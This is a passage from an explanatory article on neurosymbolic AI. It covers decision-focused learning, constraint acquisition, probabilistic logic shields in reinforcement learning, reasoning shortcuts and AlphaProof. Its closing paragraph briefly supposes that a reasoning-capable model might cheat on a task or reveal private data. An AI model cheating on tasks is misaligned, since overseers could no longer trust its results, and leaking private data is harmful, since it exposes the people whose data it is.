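Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) explains when decision-focused training helps. If costs add up, the solver needs only the average cost of each option in the given conditions, so a predictor that can learn those averages leads to the best decisions without decision-focused training. The training helps when the predictor is too simple to be right everywhere, because it puts the errors where they don't make decisions worse. In Liu's example, one route has a fixed cost and the other's cost depends on the weather. The best-fitting straight line switches routes at the wrong point, while a line with a worse fit switches at almost exactly the right one. If the predictor can learn the averages, decision-focused training may need more data, because it discards cost information that doesn't affect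 the choice.

Training time is the other drawback. On the scheduling problems in the survey, methods that called the solver for every example took almost 100 times as long per pass as ordinary prediction. Storing old solutions and calling the solver only 5% of the time removed much of the difference, and the best of these methods usually matched SPO+ on regret. After training, a decision takes one call to the solver either way.

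Much of the work since 2025 tries to take the solver out of training altogether. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (Berden et al., 2025), from KU Leuven, uses the fact that a linear problem always has a best solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow. A corner is optimal if no neighbouring corner is better, so training can compare the known best corner with its neighbours. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) points out that the best corners must still be computed beforehand, and proposes a method that needs only the true costs. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee et al., 2026) filters out the part of the prediction error that cannot affect the decision, and reports lower regret and faster training than other methods in most settings. For problems that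 do need a solver, *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) replaces many of the solver calls with a learned estimate that is quick to compute, and its decisions were as good or better on all but one benchmark. Repeated solving is thus a much smaller obstacle than when TAILOR wrote its roadmap, at least for linear problems.

### Learning the constraints

So far, a person has supplied the constraints. A program can also learn them from past plans labelled acceptable or unacceptable, or by asking someone who knows the rules.

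Suppose the depot has two vans and three loads: bread, solvent and tiles. The program considers only rules about pairs of loads, such as "in different vans" or "the first in a lower-numbered van than the second". It proposes complete or partial plans, and the planner says whether each is acceptable.

| Proposed plan | Planner's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Bread, solvent and tiles in van 1 | No | The plan breaks at least one rule |
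| Bread and tiles in van 1 | Yes | These two may share a van |
| Solvent and tiles in van 1 | Yes | These two may share a van, so the rule concerns bread and solvent |
| Bread in van 1, solvent in van 2 | Yes | Bread need not have the higher number |
| Bread in van 2, solvent in van 1 | Yes | Bread need not have the lower number, so the rule is "in different vans" |

The steps follow the general scheme in *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023), from KU Leuven: find a plan that the user rejects, find which variables caused the rejection, then find the relation between them.

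Five questions for one rule is a lot when 50 loads make 1,225 pairs, each with several possible rules. QuAcq, an algorithm by Christian Bessiere of Montpellier and colleagues, learns one constraint from each rejected plan. MultiAcq can learn several, but the number of questions grows in proportion to the size of the plan. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) reduced this to logarithmic growth. The method is similar to repeatedly halving a list, which narrows 1,000 items to one in about ten steps.

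In *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023) still named the large number of questions as a main limitation. Their method, also from KU Leuven, starts with a few variables and the candidate rules about them, then gradually adds more.

Learning from past plans avoids questioning the user but can cause a different error. If solvent happened to travel in van 2 in every recorded plan, the program may conclude that it must. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) addresses such false rules by using questions to refine what the program has learned. Tsouros and Guns also released PyConA, a Python library for constraint learning, in 2025.

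### What the solver guarantees

A correct solver returns only plans that satisfy the constraints it was given. If it also finishes its search, the plan it returns is the best one under the stated costs. These guarantees do not cover what a model has learned.

Predicting a cost wrongly is usually less serious than getting a constraint wrong. If the depot's planner specifies that bread and solvent must travel apart, the solver will separate them however badly a network predicts the traffic, and the worst outcome is an expensive route. The survey by Mandi and colleagues describes a search engine built this way, in which a network predicts how relevant each document is and the solver ranks the documents under a fixed limit on unequal exposure between groups. It did better on both relevance and fairness than earlier systems that treated fairness as a penalty. Bad cost predictions can still be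 serious if rare failures are very expensive, because most methods minimise average regret. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) proposes minimising the average over the worst cases instead.

A wrong constraint can make the plan unacceptable. If a learned rule is too strict, the solver discards good plans without anyone noticing. If the program never learns the rule about solvent, the solver may put solvent next to the bread, and the plan will still satisfy every constraint the solver was given. The same happens when the rule is right but a number in it is wrongly predicted, such as a misread weight. The plan then satisfies the rule as written but breaks it in practice.

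For such cases, *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) adds a correction rule that makes the plan feasible once the true values are known, and measures regret after the correction. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (2025), from KU Leuven, also deals with predicted values inside constraints. A correction helps only if the true values become known early enough to act on them. For example, the depot can send a second person if a load is found to be heavy while the van is still in the yard, but not once the van is at the customer's door.

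## Does integration make AI more trustworthy?

TAILOR claimed that integrated systems help meet many requirements of trustworthy AI. It also made the much stronger claim that trustworthy AI is impossible without them. The evidence on the weaker claim comes mainly from research on explainability and safety, two of the project's six dimensions of trustworthiness.

### Proofs as explanations

A system that reaches its answer by applying rules can show its proof, which lists the rules and facts it used. De Raedt told Demers that such a proof "is, in a sense, the explanation". In the burglar alarm program, the system can report that the camera network gave burglary a probability of 0.8 and that a burglary sets off the alarm. If several proofs lead to the same answer, it can report the most likely one.

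In its roadmap, TAILOR distinguished systems that are transparent by design from explanations constructed afterwards for a black box, for instance by training a simpler model to imitate it. The simpler model may work quite differently from the original. A proof avoids this problem if the rules are part of the architecture, because the system computed its answer from them. If the rules served only as a penalty during training, a proof built from them would be another explanation constructed afterwards.

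De Raedt conceded that a proof does not let him look deep inside the neural network. The homeowner learns that the network detected a burglar, but not what in the picture led it to do so. De Raedt also values constraints because people who know that a system will always obey certain rules have some grounds for trusting it, even without a full explanation.

This argument is not backed by measurements. De Raedt cited no study of whether people understand a system better when they see its proofs, and in 2022 TAILOR still listed the lack of standard measures of how well people understand explanations as an open problem.

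### Shields that weigh actions by risk

Safety is easier to measure, because researchers can count how often a system breaks a rule. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some errors can be dangerous. A shield checks the agent's actions against safety rules and blocks the unsafe ones. Traditional shields treat every action as either safe or unsafe, so they have to convert an uncertain sensor reading to a yes or no.

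Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, wrote the safety rules as a ProbLog program instead. Neural networks estimate from an image where the obstacles are, the program works out how likely each action is to be safe, and the shield adjusts the agent's choices accordingly:

$$\pi^+(a\mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\;\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\;\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

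Here *s* is the situation, *a* is an action, π is the probability that the agent would choose it, and π⁺ is that probability after shielding. In the paper's example, a car's sensors give a probability of 0.8 for an obstacle in front, 0.2 for one on the left and 0.5 for one on the right. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The table also assumes that turning towards an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking and doing nothing are always safe.

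| Action | Before shielding | Probability of being safe | After shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The shield raises the probability of a safe action from 0.52 to 0.68. Yang and colleagues proved that it can never make the agent less safe by the program's own estimates. But the car still accelerates 27% of the time, even though that will probably end in a crash, because the shield rules out an action completely only if the program gives it no chance of being safe. Training therefore adds a penalty for risky behaviour, calculated like the semantic loss, to push the agent itself towards safer choices. In the experiments, using the shield and the penalty together led to fewer violations than using either alone.

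The researchers tested the method in three simple games: collecting stars without touching a fire, doing the same with moving fires, and driving round a track without touching the grass. Each game had two versions, and every agent trained for 600,000 steps. The sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99%. Agents with the probabilistic shield committed 51% fewer violations than agents without a shield and 24.5% fewer than agents with a traditional shield, and they earned slightly more reward.

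This comparison is a suitable test of the modest claim because the task is the same with and without the rules. The shield prevented almost all violations in the easier game, where the fires were fixed, but less than a third when the fires moved.

In the driving game, the safety model was incomplete because the shield had readings of where the grass was, but not of the car's speed or how far it would slide. Even with perfect sensors, the car left the track more often with a traditional shield than with no shield. The probabilistic shield still reduced violations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent being free to act slightly unsafely and learn from the result.

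A shield can also consider several steps ahead, but the cost rises steeply. The table shows this for the game with moving fires.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (seconds) | Violations (relative scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not reported |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look ahead that needs less computation. The agent chooses among longer behaviours, such as driving to the next junction, and a neural network learns from experience how likely each behaviour is to finish without a violation. Estimating the risk of a whole behaviour matters because small risks add up. If each of ten steps is safe with probability 0.98, the probability that all ten are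 safe is only about 0.82.

They tested the method in a simulated town where, 30% of the time, the agent had to repeat its previous move, as if by inertia. Compared with the one-step version, the new shield reduced violations by 75%, and by 98% if the network had learned its estimates in a separate phase beforehand. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

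However, the safety estimate for a whole drive now comes partly from a trained network, which can be wrong. Ascari and colleagues also assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so their figures do not show how well the method works when the rules are wrong or the sensors are noisy. Their funders include the Flemish government and the European Research Council, but not TAILOR. De Raedt's group published the original shields while TAILOR was running, in a preprint that lists no funder.

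### Right answers from wrong symbols

Yang and colleagues trained their sensors in advance on images made for that purpose. Many neurosymbolic systems have no labels for their symbols and learn them only from final answers, as DeepProbLog learned to read digits from sums. Such a system can learn a reasoning shortcut.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a small example. A network reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and a rule called exclusive-or outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

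| True digits | Correct answer | Digits as read | System's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

All four answers are right even though every digit is misread, so task accuracy is 100% and symbol accuracy is 0%. More training data would not help, because the table already covers every case. The rule is also correct, but it fits the swapped reading as well as the right one, so it does not steer training towards the right one.

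Adding the digits would expose the swap, since two zeros would give a sum of 2. But addition has shortcuts too if there are too few training examples. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) considers a training set with only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training set removes the shortcut, because the first forces the network to read 5 correctly and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

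The same ambiguity appears in driving. Suppose a car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light, and the training data record only whether it should have stopped. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights still makes the right decision every time. In a simplified version with three symbols (pedestrian, red light and green light), seven of the eight possible combinations mean "stop", so a "stop" label is very little evidence of what was on the road.

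The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes an autonomous ambulance with an extra rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the ambulance may drive at them without breaking any of its rules.

Marconato (University of Trento, a TAILOR partner) and colleagues list four benefits of neurosymbolic systems: accurate answers, compliance with the rules, reusable symbols and explanations that people can follow. Shortcuts preserve accuracy and compliance but can ruin the symbols and explanations. In the driving example, the car stops for a pedestrian, but its explanation cites a red light. The reasoning is logically valid but starts from a false premise. This is awkward for TAILOR because work package 4 concentrated on explainability. Formal verification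 has the same weakness, since a proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" guarantees little if that symbol responds to something else.

It is unclear how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but Marconato and colleagues point to many cases in standard benchmarks. Engineers cannot find shortcuts by checking final answers. They can analyse the task before training, but according to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest change that removes the shortcuts is NP-hard.

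### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. This may not be enough, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get the others wrong. Twenty yes-or-no symbols have about a million possible combinations. Marconato and colleagues describe several remedies that take less effort, each with its own limits.

| Remedy | Why it helps | Cost or limit |
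|---|---|---|
| Label a few examples of each symbol | The network compares new objects with known ones | Examples of the same symbol must look alike to the network |
| Train on a related task as well | A wrong reading may fail the second task | Someone must label the second task |
| Add rules | Extra rules can separate two symbols | Needs expertise, and some rules, such as addition, leave nothing to add |
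| Reconstruct the image from the symbols | Different digits then need different symbols | Does not prevent swaps, and is very difficult for street scenes |
| Process each object separately | The network cannot mix up two objects | Something must first separate the objects |

A second task would rule out the swapped reading in the exclusive-or example. If the system must also determine whether both digits are 1, the swapped reading gives the wrong answer when they are, because it turns two ones into two zeros.

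Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies. Five prevented every shortcut on variants of the digit-addition task. Researchers had tested four of the ten, including labels for the symbols, on real driving scenes, and none prevented every shortcut there.

If a shortcut remains, the system can at least assign less confidence to the affected symbols, but this is difficult to achieve. Given images of a 1 and a 0 in the exclusive-or task, a well-calibrated system would assign a probability of 0.5 to "1, 0" and 0.5 to "0, 1". But many systems treat the two digits as independent. If each digit has a 50% chance of being 1, all four pairs get a probability of 0.25, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", which give the wrong answer. Training therefore favours a network that assigns high probability to one reading, whether or not it is correct.

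A method called bears (2024) works around this by training five to ten networks to find different readings and averaging their outputs. The networks agree only on the symbols that the task determines. NeSyDM (2026) uses a single model that fills in the symbols step by step, and it matches or improves on bears in experiments. Neither method removes the shortcut, but both can show people which symbols to label first.

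Bortolotti and colleagues found that getting good symbols is "far-from-solved" for both integrated systems and neural networks alone, so shortcuts do not prove that integration makes AI less trustworthy. But an integrated system's symbols have names, which creates a danger that an ordinary black box does not have. A person who reads "red light" in an explanation will assume that the symbol stands for a red light, even when it doesn't.

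### Is integration necessary?

The strong claim rests partly on what neural networks cannot do alone. In 2022 TAILOR wrote in the roadmap that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, could not perform logical reasoning "or even very simple deductions". It blamed their lack of integration with formal ways of representing knowledge. In September 2025 De Raedt told Demers that he had never expected programs to write other programs as well as language models now do. But he said that logical reasoning with guarantees, with language models serving as reliable proof systems, was "not happening yet".

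In 2024 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which pairs a language model with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and Lean checked each proof.

AlphaProof's language model learned to do difficult reasoning without the tight integration that work package 4 pursued, although it trained on proofs that Lean had accepted.

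The guarantees, too, came from symbolic AI. A language model can write a convincing proof that contains a mistake, but these proofs can be relied on because a checker applied fixed logical rules to each step. A defender of TAILOR could fairly say that learning and reasoning were both needed, but they were joined only loosely. The model proposes a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the checker's logic stays outside the network.

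Such a loose connection works well for proofs because the checker can examine everything that matters to the conclusion, so nobody has to trust the model. In the delivery depot, however, a program that checks the plan cannot detect whether the network misread a parcel's weight. Tight integration may still help there by improving the network's training, but reasoning shortcuts limit that benefit because the rules may not determine what the symbols mean.

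Even a checked proof covers only the statement that someone wrote down. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a mistranslation could have led to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Likewise, a proof that a program cannot crash on inputs up to a set size would not cover larger inputs or other kinds of failure.

The ability to reason does not make a model trustworthy in other respects either. A model that can prove theorems may still reveal private data or cheat on a task. To use a shield against cheating, engineers would first have to define cheating in logical rules, which is much harder than defining where the grass begins.
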